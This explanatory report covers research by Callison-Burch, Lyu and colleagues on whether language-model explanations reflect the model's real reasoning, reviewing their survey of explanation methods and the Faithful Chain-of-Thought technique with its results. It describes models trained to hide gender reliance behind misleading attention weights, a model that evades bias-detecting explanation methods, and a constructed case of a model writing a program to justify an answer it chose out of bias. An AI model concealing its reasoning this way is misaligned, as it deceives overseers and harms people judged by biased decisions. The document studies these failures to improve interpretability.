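# Chris Callison-Burch's research on faithful explanations of language model reasoning

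## What is a faithful explanation, and what did the survey find?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Many models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has worked with Qing Lyu, Marianna Apidianaki and others on whether these steps are the reasons behind the model's answer. Their two main works on the question are a survey of methods for explaining language models and a paper proposing a technique called Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Faithful CoT).

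The first example in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) is a school arithmetic problem that shows the difficulty. John has 13 Lego sets and sells them for $15 each. He buys 8 video games for $20 each and has $5 left. How many sets does he still have? He spent $160 and kept $5, so he took in $165, which is the price of 11 sets, and 2 remain. In its chain of thought, the model instead multiplies 13 by $15 to get $195, calculates that the games cost $160, and adds the leftover $5 to the $195 to get $200. It then gives the answer as 0.

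The chain wrongly assumes that John sold every set, but the authors' concern is that the answer, 0, appears nowhere in the reasoning and does not follow from the $200 on which the chain ends. A charitable reader could infer that John has no sets left after selling all 13, but this step is missing from the chain. Nobody can tell from the text alone how the model got to 0.

The output came from standard CoT, this report's name for the prompting technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The user places a few worked examples, typically eight, before the question, each with its reasoning spelled out, and the model continues the pattern. It generates the reasoning and the answer as one string of ordinary text. The earlier words can influence the later ones, but nothing in the procedure forces the answer to depend on the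 reasoning steps. Wei and colleagues had described the chain as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", and the toy-seller example is a reply to that claim.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how understandable and convincing the explanation is to people. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) uses two extreme cases to show that neither property implies the other. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) A copy of all the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, would be a perfectly faithful explanation of a prediction, but it would convince no one because no one could read it. If someone instead asked people which features of the input they would rely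 on and presented their answer as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

Lyu is the first author of both works. Callison-Burch supervised Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (2024), and Apidianaki, a senior researcher at Pennsylvania, co-supervised it. The three posted the survey in September 2022 and published it in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2024. In between, the three and five others, including Havaldar, posted the Faithful CoT paper on 31 January 2023 and published it in conference proceedings that November, so the final version of the survey can discuss it.

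### Why unfaithful explanations are dangerous

The survey reviews over 110 methods that try to explain why a model made a particular prediction. It does not cover the related question of what a model knows. Lyu and colleagues separate the two because earlier work had often assumed that a model uses whatever it encodes. They cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded tense and grammatical number even though neither was relevant to the task. The distinction still matters for current research. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), for instance, compares signs in a model's internal states of whether a mathematics problem is solvable with the verdict in the written chain of thought. By the survey's reasoning, such signs would show that the information is present, but showing that the answer depended on it would require a further test.

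An explanation is supposed to reveal how a prediction came about, so an unfaithful one fails at its purpose. It may also lead people to trust a wrong prediction because the reasons sound good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on which the survey relies heavily, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in this situation.

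An explanation can also hide a bias, and Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easily. Attention is a component of most modern language models. It gives each word (or the model's internal representation of it) a weight, the weights sum to one, and the model combines the representations in those proportions. Many researchers had read a high weight as a sign that the word mattered to the prediction. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where most surgeons were men. They thinned out the female surgeons and male physicians further, to encourage the models to use gender. Then they added a penalty to the training objective:

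penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

Here *a* is the total attention on gender words such as "he" and "Ms.", 1 − *a* is the attention on all other words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when gender words get no attention, and it grows without limit as *a* approaches 1.

Manipulating the simplest model reduced its attention on gender words from 51.4% to 1.3%, while its accuracy went from 96.3% to 96.2%. When the researchers removed the gender information, accuracy was 93.8%, so the manipulated model was still using that information despite placing little attention on it. The difference in accuracy is small, but a second task provides stronger evidence. In that task, the model predicted a person's gender, which the researchers had labeled from the pronouns alone. The same kind of model scored 100% with the pronouns and 66.8% without them. After the manipulation, it put 0.8%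 of its attention on the pronouns and still scored 99.2%. In a study with human participants, the manipulated weights misled people into thinking that a gender-biased occupation model did not rely on gender.

### Six ways of testing for faithfulness

Researchers have not agreed on how to test whether an explanation misleads in this way. Jacovi and Goldberg propose five principles for such a test. Researchers should say which property they are evaluating. They should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They should not rely on human-supplied correct answers either, since a good method has to explain a model's errors as well as its successes. They should test models described as inherently interpretable in the same way as any other. Finally, they should not treat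 better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible and would make better decisions, though the highlighting shows nothing about how the model decides.

Against this background Lyu and colleagues sort the existing tests into six kinds.

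| Test | What it measures | Assumption behind it | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | Whether a method meets conditions that any faithful method must meet | The chosen conditions really are necessary | Yes, for exposing failures |
| Predictive power | How well the explanation allows an observer to predict the model's outputs | An explanation that leads to a different output is unfaithful | Yes, with no simulator or with a model as simulator |
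| Robustness | Whether similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations | Similar inputs and outputs mean similar reasoning | No |
| Perturbation-based | How much the output changes after the removal of supposedly important features | Features contribute independently, and the damaged input is not itself the cause of the change | No; the authors urge caution |
| White-box | Whether the explanation matches reasons known in advance | Success in a simplified case carries over to real ones | Yes, as a sanity check |
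| Human perception | Whether the explanation matches people's own reasons | Models reason as people do | No |

The value of an axiomatic test depends on the axiom. The authors accept, for example, that replacing a model's weights with random numbers should change the explanations along with the predictions. They reject the axiom that two models with identical outputs must receive identical explanations, since different sorting algorithms can return the same ordered list by quite different procedures. A method can pass every test based on sound axioms and still be unfaithful, although the authors grant that each pass adds some confidence.

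Predictive power, also called simulatability, is tested most rigorously when the explanation can generate predictions by itself, as a list of rules can. Otherwise a person or a second model, called the simulator, has to guess the first model's output from the explanation. The explanation may then give the answer away. In a task where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, an explanation that contains "not" is a strong hint, and the explanation could even be the label itself. This leakage is harder to prevent when the simulator is a model, because a model can use cues that no person would notice, even a punctuation mark. The survey still leaves human simulators off its recommended list. When a person guesses wrongly, the explanation may be unfaithful or merely unclear, and people also find it hard to set aside their own view of the right answer. As in the sorting example,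 an explanation could also predict every output correctly and still describe the wrong procedure.

For a white-box test, researchers build a case in which they know what information the model must use. For example, they might label film reviews positive or negative at random, then change every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the rest. Any model that then beats chance must be using the articles, so a faithful method should point to them. Researchers can also apply the explanation method to a transparent model, such as a decision tree, whose reasons can be read directly. The survey calls white-box tests a sanity check because real tasks are messier.

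Robustness does not work as a test of faithfulness because a model may reason differently about two nearly identical inputs. It could recognise one cat by the shape of its body and another by its ears, and faithful explanations of the two decisions would then have to differ. Stable explanations are easier for people to follow, so the survey supports keeping robustness as a measure for that purpose. It takes a similar view of human perception tests, which it says measure only plausibility.

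Perturbation-based tests are widely used, and the objections to them are more technical. If a tester deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and the prediction changes, the words may have mattered, or the remaining text may have become nonsense unlike anything in the model's training data. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these two causes for images by also removing the supposedly important features from the training data and retraining. Their models kept decent accuracy with 90% of the input features removed, which suggests that much of the drop in earlier tests occurred because the damaged images were unlike the training data. But the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. The survey also objects that these tests are circular, because scoring an explanation by what happens when features are removed treats one explanation method, deletion, as the truth.

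The survey advises researchers to use more than one of the recommended tests, define faithfulness before the evaluation begins, and state where their assumptions fail. It says that it does not test the methods it covers because there is no accepted standard to apply, and that it does not rank the families of methods because each family is too varied. Its verdicts therefore rest on arguments about how the methods work and on other people's experiments, whose results it describes as often incompatible.

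### Five families of methods

The survey introduces its five families using the example of a film review, "This movie is great. I love it.", which a model classifies as positive. Methods in the first four families are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the prediction.

Similarity-based methods explain a prediction by citing training examples, such as "The movie is awesome", that the model represents similarly to the review. Doctors do something similar when they reason from past cases. Researchers have mostly asked people whether these explanations seem adequate, and have rarely checked whether they are faithful.

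Analysis of model-internal structures looks at individual neurons or attention weights, and might show that "great" and "love" have the highest weights. The experiment with the surgeons is part of a long dispute over these methods. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce practically the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that people had constructed those weights by hand and that no trained model had learned them. Pruthi and colleagues then trained models that did learn misleading weights. Others have since defended attention as an explanation in translation, where changing certain weights substantially alters the output.

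Backpropagation-based methods calculate how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in each word. They would rank "great" and "love" highest if the prediction responds most to changes in those words. The simplest measure is the gradient, but Lyu and colleagues use a linear model to show that it can misrepresent a feature's contribution. If the output is a sum of terms *wᵢxᵢ*, the gradient for feature *i* is the weight *wᵢ*, while the feature's contribution is *wᵢxᵢ*. A feature with a small weight and a very large value can therefore dominate the output and still have a small gradient. Neural networks can also saturate, which means that a function flattens out at large values, so the gradient is close to zero for a feature that contributed a great deal. Later variants fix some of these problems.

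In counterfactual intervention, a researcher masks "great", or replaces it with "OK", and checks whether the probability of "positive" falls. This family of methods is the best grounded in causal theory, and its developers test for faithfulness more often than others. But in the sentence "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", either adjective is enough for a negative verdict, so deleting one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited another weakness by building a model that detects altered inputs, uses a sensitive feature such as race on genuine inputs, and ignores it on altered ones. Explanation methods that probe a model with altered inputs would then report no bias.

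Self-explanatory models produce the explanation as part of making the prediction. For example, one might label the review positive and add that the words "great" and "love" show the writer's approval. Standard CoT and Faithful CoT are both in this group. In Faithful CoT, the model writes its reasoning steps partly in code, and a separate program executes them. An explanation produced with the answer can still be unfaithful, as the toy seller example shows, and the authors ask for extra caution even about models said to be faithful by construction.

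### What the authors want from future work

Among open problems, Lyu and colleagues list first the need for a common framework for measuring faithfulness, and perhaps another for judging the measures. They knew of only one study that had systematically compared a set of metrics. Most methods explain predictions through single words or pixels, and they would like explanations that use higher-level features, such as syntax or world knowledge, and show how features combine. They also want methods that handle text generation and other structured outputs, since most existing work covers classification or picking out a span of text.

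Other gaps concern how people can use explanations. A user who learns that a model relies on the wrong features may not know whether to change the data, the architecture or the training procedure. The survey describes explanations that users can interact with as promising. It also suggests developing a theory of when explanations improve a model's accuracy and when they reduce it, because published results show both effects.

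The survey does not treat faithfulness as sufficient. It says explanations should also help people make decisions, find faults in a model or learn something, and it calls the existing findings on this "quite disappointing". In its example, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people made decisions together with a model. The explanations rarely made the decisions more accurate, and they increased people's trust in the model's predictions even when the predictions were wrong.

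## How does Faithful Chain-of-Thought work, and what did the experiments show?

In Faithful CoT, the language model writes a program, and a separate piece of software, the solver, runs it to get the answer. Lyu and colleagues call these two stages Translation and Problem Solving. The solver is deterministic, so the same program always produces the same answer.

In the authors' notation, the model translates a question Q into a reasoning chain C. The chain mixes comments in ordinary language, C_NL, with code in a symbolic language, C_SL. The solver then computes the answer A from the code alone:

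Q → (C_NL, C_SL), by the language model

C_SL → A, by the solver

In standard CoT, the answer A need not follow from the reasoning chain C, as the toy-seller example showed. This also makes the chain hard to debug, because a user who corrects a mistake in it and has the model generate the answer again may still get a wrong answer. When a user corrects a line of code in Faithful CoT, the solver computes the new answer from the corrected code.

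### From question to program

The model learns the format from worked examples in the prompt. Suppose there are 3 cars in a parking lot, 2 more arrive, and someone asks how many there are now. The model splits the problem into subquestions. In a comment for each one, it notes which earlier subquestions the answer depends on and quotes any part of the problem that supports it. It then writes a line of Python that answers the subquestion.

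| Subquestion | Python line | Depends on | Supporting quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many cars are there in the beginning? | `n_cars_begin = 3` | Nothing | "there are 3 cars in the parking lot" |
| 2. How many cars arrive? | `n_cars_arrive = 2` | Nothing | "2 more cars arrive" |
| 3. How many cars are in the parking lot? | `n_cars_total = n_cars_begin + n_cars_arrive` | 1 and 2 | None |

The Python interpreter ignores the comments and runs the three lines. It stores 3 and 2, adds them and gets 5, a number that appears nowhere in the model's output. When a problem needs a fact that the question leaves out, such as the number of days in a week, the model cites "external knowledge" as the support.

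Other tasks need other languages and solvers. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, the model first writes that a pear's density is about 0.6 g/cm³ and water's is 1 g/cm³. It restates these as facts in Datalog, a language for facts and logical rules, and adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser than water. The Datalog interpreter applies the rule and returns no. The interpreter only compares the two densities supplied by the model and does not check whether they are correct.

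In the planning task, a user who has spilled a coke asks a kitchen robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with. The model uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) to write only the goal, which is for the coke to be in the trash and a sponge to be with the user. A planner, a program that searches for actions leading to a goal, then works out the eight steps: find the coke, pick it up, find the trash, put the coke there, find a sponge, pick it up, find the user, and put the sponge there.

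The family-relations task uses short stories. In one, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, Dorothy's son Vincent arrives soon after, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model records that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The solver then applies rules for combining relations, including one that makes a daughter's son a grandson, until it finds that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson.

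One of the mathematics datasets, AQuA, is an exception to this design because its questions are multiple-choice. After Python computes a number, the language model, rather than the solver, takes the last step by picking the closest option.

### How the method scored

The authors tested Faithful CoT on ten datasets in four domains: school mathematics, questions that take several steps to answer, planning and family relations. Each prompt contained 6 to 10 worked examples. The main model was Codex (code-davinci-002), an OpenAI model for writing code. The authors corrected errors in four of the datasets, such as an answer key that put the fifth anniversary of a 1958 wedding in 1961, and reran the competing methods on the corrected versions.

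Callison-Burch and his coauthors compared Faithful CoT with three other ways of prompting the same model. The first was answer-only prompting, where the worked examples contain no reasoning. The second was standard CoT. The third was Least-to-Most prompting, where the model breaks the question into subquestions but answers them in ordinary language.

A problem about roofing shows how the outputs differ. Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that. How many minutes does Royce take? The model answered 4 hours and 20 minutes with answer-only prompting, 120 with standard CoT and 84 with Least-to-Most. With Faithful CoT, it wrote code that converted Rob's time to minutes, doubled it and added 40, and Python returned the correct answer, 280.

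The table shows the percentage of correct answers under greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with the most probable next word or part of a word.

| Dataset | Task | Answer only | Standard CoT | Least-to-Most | Faithful CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics, up to 8 steps | 19.6 | 63.3 | 38.3 | 72.3 |
| SVAMP | School mathematics | 69.5 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 83.4 |
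| MultiArith | School mathematics, mostly 1 or 2 steps | 43.8 | 96.5 | 74.0 | 98.8 |
| ASDiv | School mathematics, mostly 1 or 2 steps | 72.1 | 80.0 | 76.5 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 31.5 | 42.1 | 40.6 | 47.2 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 63.9 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 63.0 |
| Date Understanding | Working out a date | 51.3 | 59.9 | 76.6 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 71.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
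| SayCan | Planning for a kitchen robot | 82.5 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 89.3 |
| CLUTRR | Family relations | 42.0 | 48.5 | 47.2 | 58.9 |

Faithful CoT beat standard CoT on nine of the ten datasets and beat all three baselines on eight. Its lead over standard CoT is only 0.2 points on ASDiv and three of the 103 test requests on SayCan, but it is much larger on GSM8K and CLUTRR. The worked examples for CLUTRR were stories that take two or three steps, while the test stories take up to ten.

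The paper's abstract reports relative gains, which look bigger than the differences in percentage points. The 21.4% gain on CLUTRR, for example, is a rise of 10.4 points. The abstract also reports an average gain of 5.5% on the three question-answering datasets, but nearly all of it comes from Date Understanding, and the score on StrategyQA fell by 9.5 points.

The researchers also had the model write 40 chains for each question and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, this raised standard CoT to 78.0 and Faithful CoT to 80.0, so the lead shrank from nine points to two. On CLUTRR, the lead grew, with Faithful CoT at 71.9 and standard CoT at 45.7. The choice of worked examples mattered little on GSM8K, where the greedy score stayed between 71.1 and 72.6 with five other sets.

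### Why StrategyQA went wrong

StrategyQA contains questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The model has to infer that the answer depends on when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented. Faithful CoT did slightly worse on this dataset than prompting without reasoning.

To find out why, Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that standard CoT got right and Faithful CoT got wrong. In 29% of them the Datalog program was invalid, which they think was probably mainly because Codex had seen little Datalog in training. In another 24% the model generated subquestions endlessly. Asked whether potatoes are native to Europe, it placed them in the Andes, placed the Andes in South America, and continued through the solar system and the multiverse to the "Quindecaverse". Irrelevant subquestions accounted for 17% of the errors, while wrong facts and faulty reasoning from correct facts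 accounted for 10% each.

Callison-Burch and his co-authors suggest that the Datalog in the prompt also interfered with the model's ordinary language, and that much of the difficulty of StrategyQA lies in recalling facts, where a solver is less useful. They expected further training on Datalog to help. But in their summary of the project on the DebugML blog, they report that Faithful CoT scored only 54.0 on StrategyQA with GPT-4, a later and generally much stronger OpenAI model than Codex. That is nine points below Codex's score and close to chance on yes-or-no questions. Either GPT-4 also lacked practice in Datalog or the language was not the main problem.

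### What the solver contributes

In a further test, the authors removed the solver and had the model state the answer itself after writing the program. Accuracy fell from 72.3 to 21.5 on GSM8K, from 81.6 to 57.9 on Date Understanding and from 58.9 to 40.9 on CLUTRR. On SayCan it rose slightly, from 89.3 to 90.3. The authors point out that SayCan has only three kinds of action and that each action in the plan corresponds directly to a step in the chain, so little is left for the planner to compute.

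The fall on GSM8K overstates what the solver adds to ordinary reasoning. Faithful CoT's nine-point lead over standard CoT is a better measure. Without the solver, Faithful CoT scored barely more than answer-only prompting (19.6) and far less than standard CoT (63.3), probably because a standard chain includes intermediate results, such as 13 × $15 = $195, which the model can use in the next step. A program only names these results and leaves the interpreter to compute them, so without an interpreter the model has to do the whole calculation at once.

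In November 2022, two months before the Faithful CoT paper appeared, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, reported much the same benefit when they too had models write Python programs for an interpreter to run. With Codex, PAL scored 72.0 on GSM8K and Program of Thoughts 71.6, almost the same as Faithful CoT's 72.3. When Gao and colleagues tried PAL without the interpreter, its score fell to 23.2.

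Both groups mainly wanted accuracy, whereas Lyu and colleagues wanted an explanation that people could follow. They added the structured comments and extended the approach to other symbolic languages. To compare the methods on all ten datasets, they imitated PAL and Program of Thoughts by deleting the comments from their own prompts. The scores were within two points of each other on six datasets. The version without comments did better on AQuA, and Faithful CoT did better on StrategyQA, Sports Understanding and CLUTRR. This comparison tests the comments more than the rival methods, since PAL's own prompts include comments for some tasks.

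An experiment by Gao and colleagues helps show how much of the gain in mathematics comes from better arithmetic. They replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Standard CoT's score fell from 65.6 to 23.1, while PAL's fell only from 72.0 to 61.2. They then compared standard CoT's reasoning on 25 questions with and without the large numbers. The wording was nearly identical in 16 of them, so the main fault was in the arithmetic.

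A calculator helps less on the original GSM8K questions, however, because they mostly use small numbers. Chen and colleagues found that adding one to standard CoT raised its score from 63.1 to 65.4, well short of the 71.6 for Program of Thoughts. They attribute the shortfall to the rigid procedure for putting the calculator's results back into the text, which misses some errors. The rest of the gain may come from writing the steps as code, which suits a model like Codex. Gao and colleagues found that PAL did worse than standard CoT with an older model that was weak at coding.

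Once Python does the calculating, most of the remaining errors arise in translation. Lyu and colleagues sorted 100 of the method's GSM8K errors and found that 49 came from a wrong subquestion and 24 from code that failed to answer a correct subquestion. In another 12, the model had misunderstood the problem. In one of these, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 if he eats donuts, and the model had to find the difference in his weight after five weeks. The two changes go in opposite directions, so the answer is 8.75 + 6.25 = 15 pounds. The model's program subtracts them instead, so a reader can see exactly how it arrived at 2.5.

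### Do faithfulness and accuracy go together?

Lyu and colleagues conclude that there is "a strong synergy between faithfulness and accuracy". Their results much better support their weaker claim that an explanation can be faithful without reducing accuracy, because no experiment varies only how faithful the explanation is. The solver derives the answer from code on both StrategyQA and GSM8K, yet accuracy fell on StrategyQA and rose on GSM8K.

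A simpler explanation is that the solver has two separate effects. It makes the chain faithful by deriving the answer from the program, and it raises accuracy on problems with a lot of calculation by calculating reliably. PAL and Program of Thoughts fit this explanation, since their accuracy on GSM8K rose about as much without aiming at faithfulness.

With GPT-4, the size of Faithful CoT's lead on GSM8K depends on the baseline. It scored 95.0, which is 30 points above the paper's own standard CoT baseline (64.9), but only about three points above Least-to-Most prompting (91.8) and the best published result the paper cites, OpenAI's 92.0.

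The standard CoT baseline looks weak on SVAMP too, where it scored 80.0, below the 88.4 that GPT-4 achieved with answer-only prompting. Chen and colleagues got 97.0 from GPT-4 with standard CoT on the same dataset, which is higher than Faithful CoT's 95.4. On AQuA, even the paper's own standard CoT baseline beat Faithful CoT, 75.2 to 73.6.

The paper reports that Faithful CoT has the best results to date on seven of the ten datasets, among methods that use only a few worked examples. The comparison uses Faithful CoT's score from whichever model did best, and some of the earlier records came from older models. On Date Understanding, for instance, Faithful CoT scored 95.8 with GPT-4, while PAL had scored 76.2 with Codex, so part of the difference is due to the newer model. CLUTRR had no published result for comparison, so the previous best is from the authors' own run of Least-to-Most prompting.

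OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 on 23 March 2023, during the study, so only researchers with continued access could rerun the Codex experiments. All the scores are for models from 2022 and 2023. The mathematics benchmarks are now too easy to tell leading models apart. GPT-4 had already reached 97.2 on GSM8K and 97.4 on SVAMP with Program of Thoughts.

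## How much of the model's reasoning does the guarantee cover?

Lyu and colleagues write in the abstract of the Faithful CoT paper that their method guarantees a faithful explanation of the final answer. The guarantee applies to the second stage, in which the solver runs the code C_SL and returns the answer A. The solver's only input is the code, so the code and the solver's fixed rules completely determine the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

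The guarantee does not cover the first stage, Translation, in which the language model turns the question Q into a program. Nothing in the output explains why the model wrote this program and not another. The paper states in a footnote that it does not claim this stage is interpretable, and it calls the stage "opaque" in both the limitations section and the ethics statement. The project page lists the stage's interpretability as the remaining challenge, and Lyu expresses the same reservation in the 2024 thesis.

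The conclusion of "Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" goes further and calls the chain "a faithful explanation of how the model arrives at the answer". Taken literally, this claim would cover the Translation stage, where the language model writes the program, because that is the model's only part in producing the answer.

The guarantee covers more of the work in some tasks than in others. In a school mathematics problem, the model chooses the calculation and Python carries it out. In one of the worked examples for Sports Understanding, the question is whether it is plausible that Sam Darnold, an American football quarterback, "passed the puck". The program records Darnold's sport as football and the phrase's sport as hockey, and Python checks whether the two words are the same. The guarantee covers only that check, not the knowledge used to identify the two sports.

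On the multiple-choice dataset AQuA, the guarantee does not extend to the final answer, because the language model picks the option and is not forced to pick the one closest to Python's result.

### An answer chosen in advance

Consider a constructed case, which does not come from any experiment. An employer asks whether a candidate with four years of experience should get an interview. The model settles on "no" because the candidate is a woman, and then writes a program that gives this answer:

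`years_of_experience = 4`

`years_required = 5`

`answer = years_of_experience >= years_required`

Python returns False. The guarantee holds, because the answer follows from the code. But the model would have set the requirement at three years for a man, and nothing in the program shows this.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a similar failure in models with two parts. A selector picks out some words from a text, and a predictor that sees only those words makes the prediction. In their invented example, a film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. The selector could reach a verdict from the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", because that word will lead the predictor to the same verdict. They call this a dominant selector. In Faithful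 CoT, the language model is in the selector's position, and the solver is easy to steer because it always behaves the same way.

To write an answer-first program, the model must be able to settle on an answer without the solver's help. Codex's low answer-only score on GSM8K showed that it could seldom get the right answer that way, so for most of the problems it solved with Faithful CoT, it probably did not have the answer before Python ran the code. Settling on an answer is easier with a yes-or-no question, because the model only has to favor one of two options. Stronger models can also answer more math problems directly. With answer-only prompting, GPT-4 scored 46.9 on GSM8K and 98.7 on the easier MultiArith. These scores show where a model could write an answer-first program, but they don't show that any model did.

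### Which of the survey's doubts does the solver remove?

In their survey, Lyu and colleagues had already questioned two other kinds of model whose structure alone was supposed to ensure faithfulness.

The first kind extracts a few words from the input, called a rationale, and makes its prediction from those words alone. The rationale shows which words the model used but not how it used them. For example, the predictor might respond to the number of words rather than their meaning. To see whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only the positions of the extracted words and had it guess the original model's prediction. For one model that classified film reviews, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. For the same kind of model on another dataset, it guessed correctly 33.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They point out that a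 result above chance shows that the predictor could be using the positions, but doesn't prove that it is.

The second kind, the neural module network, is closer to Faithful CoT because it also turns a question into a program. For "Are there more donuts than bagels in the image?", the program is `compare(count(donuts), count(bagels))`. But each operation is a small neural network, and the modules are usually trained only on whether the final answer is right. The module named "compare" could therefore learn to work out the whole answer and ignore the counts.

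In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues compared what such modules produced with what people expected from their names. In one example, a network correctly rejected the statement that all the dogs in a pair of images were black, although its "find" module had failed to locate one of the dogs. That module was filtering by colour as well as finding dogs. Simpler modules and extra training on the intermediate steps made the networks much more faithful but slightly less accurate.

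A deterministic solver removes both doubts for the operations it performs. In Python, `==` compares and `+` adds, and training the model doesn't change that. The interpreter's output also doesn't depend on the length of the program or the wording of its comments.

The guarantee does not cover the names that the model makes up. Python would run a program the same way even if the model had named the variable for pounds lost `pounds_gained`. A reader who relies on such names has the same problem as one who trusts the name "compare".

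The solver also doesn't stop a model from settling on its answer before it writes the program. The survey found that rationales can change when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning, and the solver doesn't prevent this either, since the model might write a different program for the reworded question. "Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" reports that accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 69.1 and 72.3 when the prompt was varied, for instance by reordering the subquestions or renaming the variables, but the programs could still have differed.

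The survey accepts the guarantee for Faithful CoT, PAL and Program of Thoughts but adds that "there is no full interpretability of the entire pipeline".

In a case study in Lyu's thesis, Lyu traces the unfaithfulness of standard CoT partly to the lack of an information bottleneck. A rationale model has this bottleneck because its predictor sees only the rationale. With standard CoT, the model sees both the question and its own reasoning when it writes the answer, so it can answer from the question and ignore the reasoning.

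In Faithful CoT, the solver computes the answer from the code alone, without access to the question, but nothing similar forces the code to depend on the comments. The model writes both in one pass with the question in its context, so a line of code need not follow the comment above it. A comment may therefore fail to explain its code, much as a standard chain of thought may fail to explain its answer.

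### Do the comments match the code?

The comments are meant to help people who cannot program follow the chain. Lyu and colleagues note that their main experiments do not force the comments and the code to agree, and their error analysis includes cases where the two conflict, so someone who reads only the comments can miss mistakes in the code. In one case, the model correctly writes that *The Lucy Show* and *JAG* are different television series, then writes a Datalog fact equating them. In another, a comment quotes the story's statement that Jason is the father of Donald's father, but the code records Donald as Jason's son instead of his grandson.

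To see what the comments contribute to accuracy, the researchers removed parts of them from the worked examples in the prompt. The "nudge" in the table is an opening line saying that a program will answer the following subquestions. The rationales are the notes on dependencies and supporting quotations.

| Prompt | GSM8K | Date Understanding | SayCan | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full comments | 72.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 58.9 |
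| No rationales | 75.4 | 83.0 | Not tested | 51.8 |
| Nudge only | 73.5 | 80.2 | Not tested | 39.6 |
| No comments | 72.8 | 79.7 | 90.3 | 9.3 |

On GSM8K, the model wrote equally good programs without comments, so it did not need them to work out the solution. On CLUTRR, the family-relations dataset, accuracy fell sharply without them, but the nudge alone restored 30 points, although it contains no reasoning about the story. The authors, who invented the notation used for CLUTRR, suggest that comments help when the symbolic language is rare in the model's training data. Part of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model what sort of output to write.

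These results measure accuracy, so they cannot show whether the comments are faithful. A more direct test would be to change a comment partway through a chain, let the model continue, and check whether the code changes to match.

Callison-Burch and his coauthors did try to enforce some agreement between the comments and the code on the mathematics datasets, using three rules: the dependencies between subquestions must not form a loop, the code for a subquestion must use every earlier result that its comment lists, and it must not use any earlier result that the comment leaves out. With all three rules in force and a majority vote over 40 chains, accuracy fell by 5.0 points on GSM8K, from 80.0 to 75.0, and by 5.9 on SVAMP, but by only 0.1 on MultiArith. The loop rule alone barely reduced accuracy.

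The drop suggests that some chains with inaccurate comments had been producing correct answers. Lyu and colleagues think some of the rules may be worth the loss because they would give users more control.

The rules still check only which results a line of code uses, not what the line does with them. The program about Martin's breakfasts satisfies all three rules even though it subtracts two weight changes that it should add. It also contains a comment with the question of how many weeks there are in five weeks. The comment cites the fact that a week has seven days, but the code below it just stores the number 5.

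### What the human evaluation measured

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so the authors also had people check the chains. They sampled 100 chains with correct answers from each of the four domains and recruited people with programming experience through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. At least three people judged each chain, and the majority verdict counted. The authors judged the planning chains themselves because they could not find Prolific participants who were sure to know PDDL.

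| Domain or dataset | Chains judged fully correct |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | 92.0% |
| Planning (SayCan) | 94.0% |
| StrategyQA | 66.7% |
| Date Understanding | 87.9% |
| Sports Understanding | 100% |
| Family relations (CLUTRR) | 88.0% |

The three question-answering datasets shared one sample of 100, so each of their percentages is based on about 33 chains. StrategyQA also had the lowest agreement between annotators. Prolific had no category for Datalog, so the StrategyQA annotators were people who knew Scala, a different programming language.

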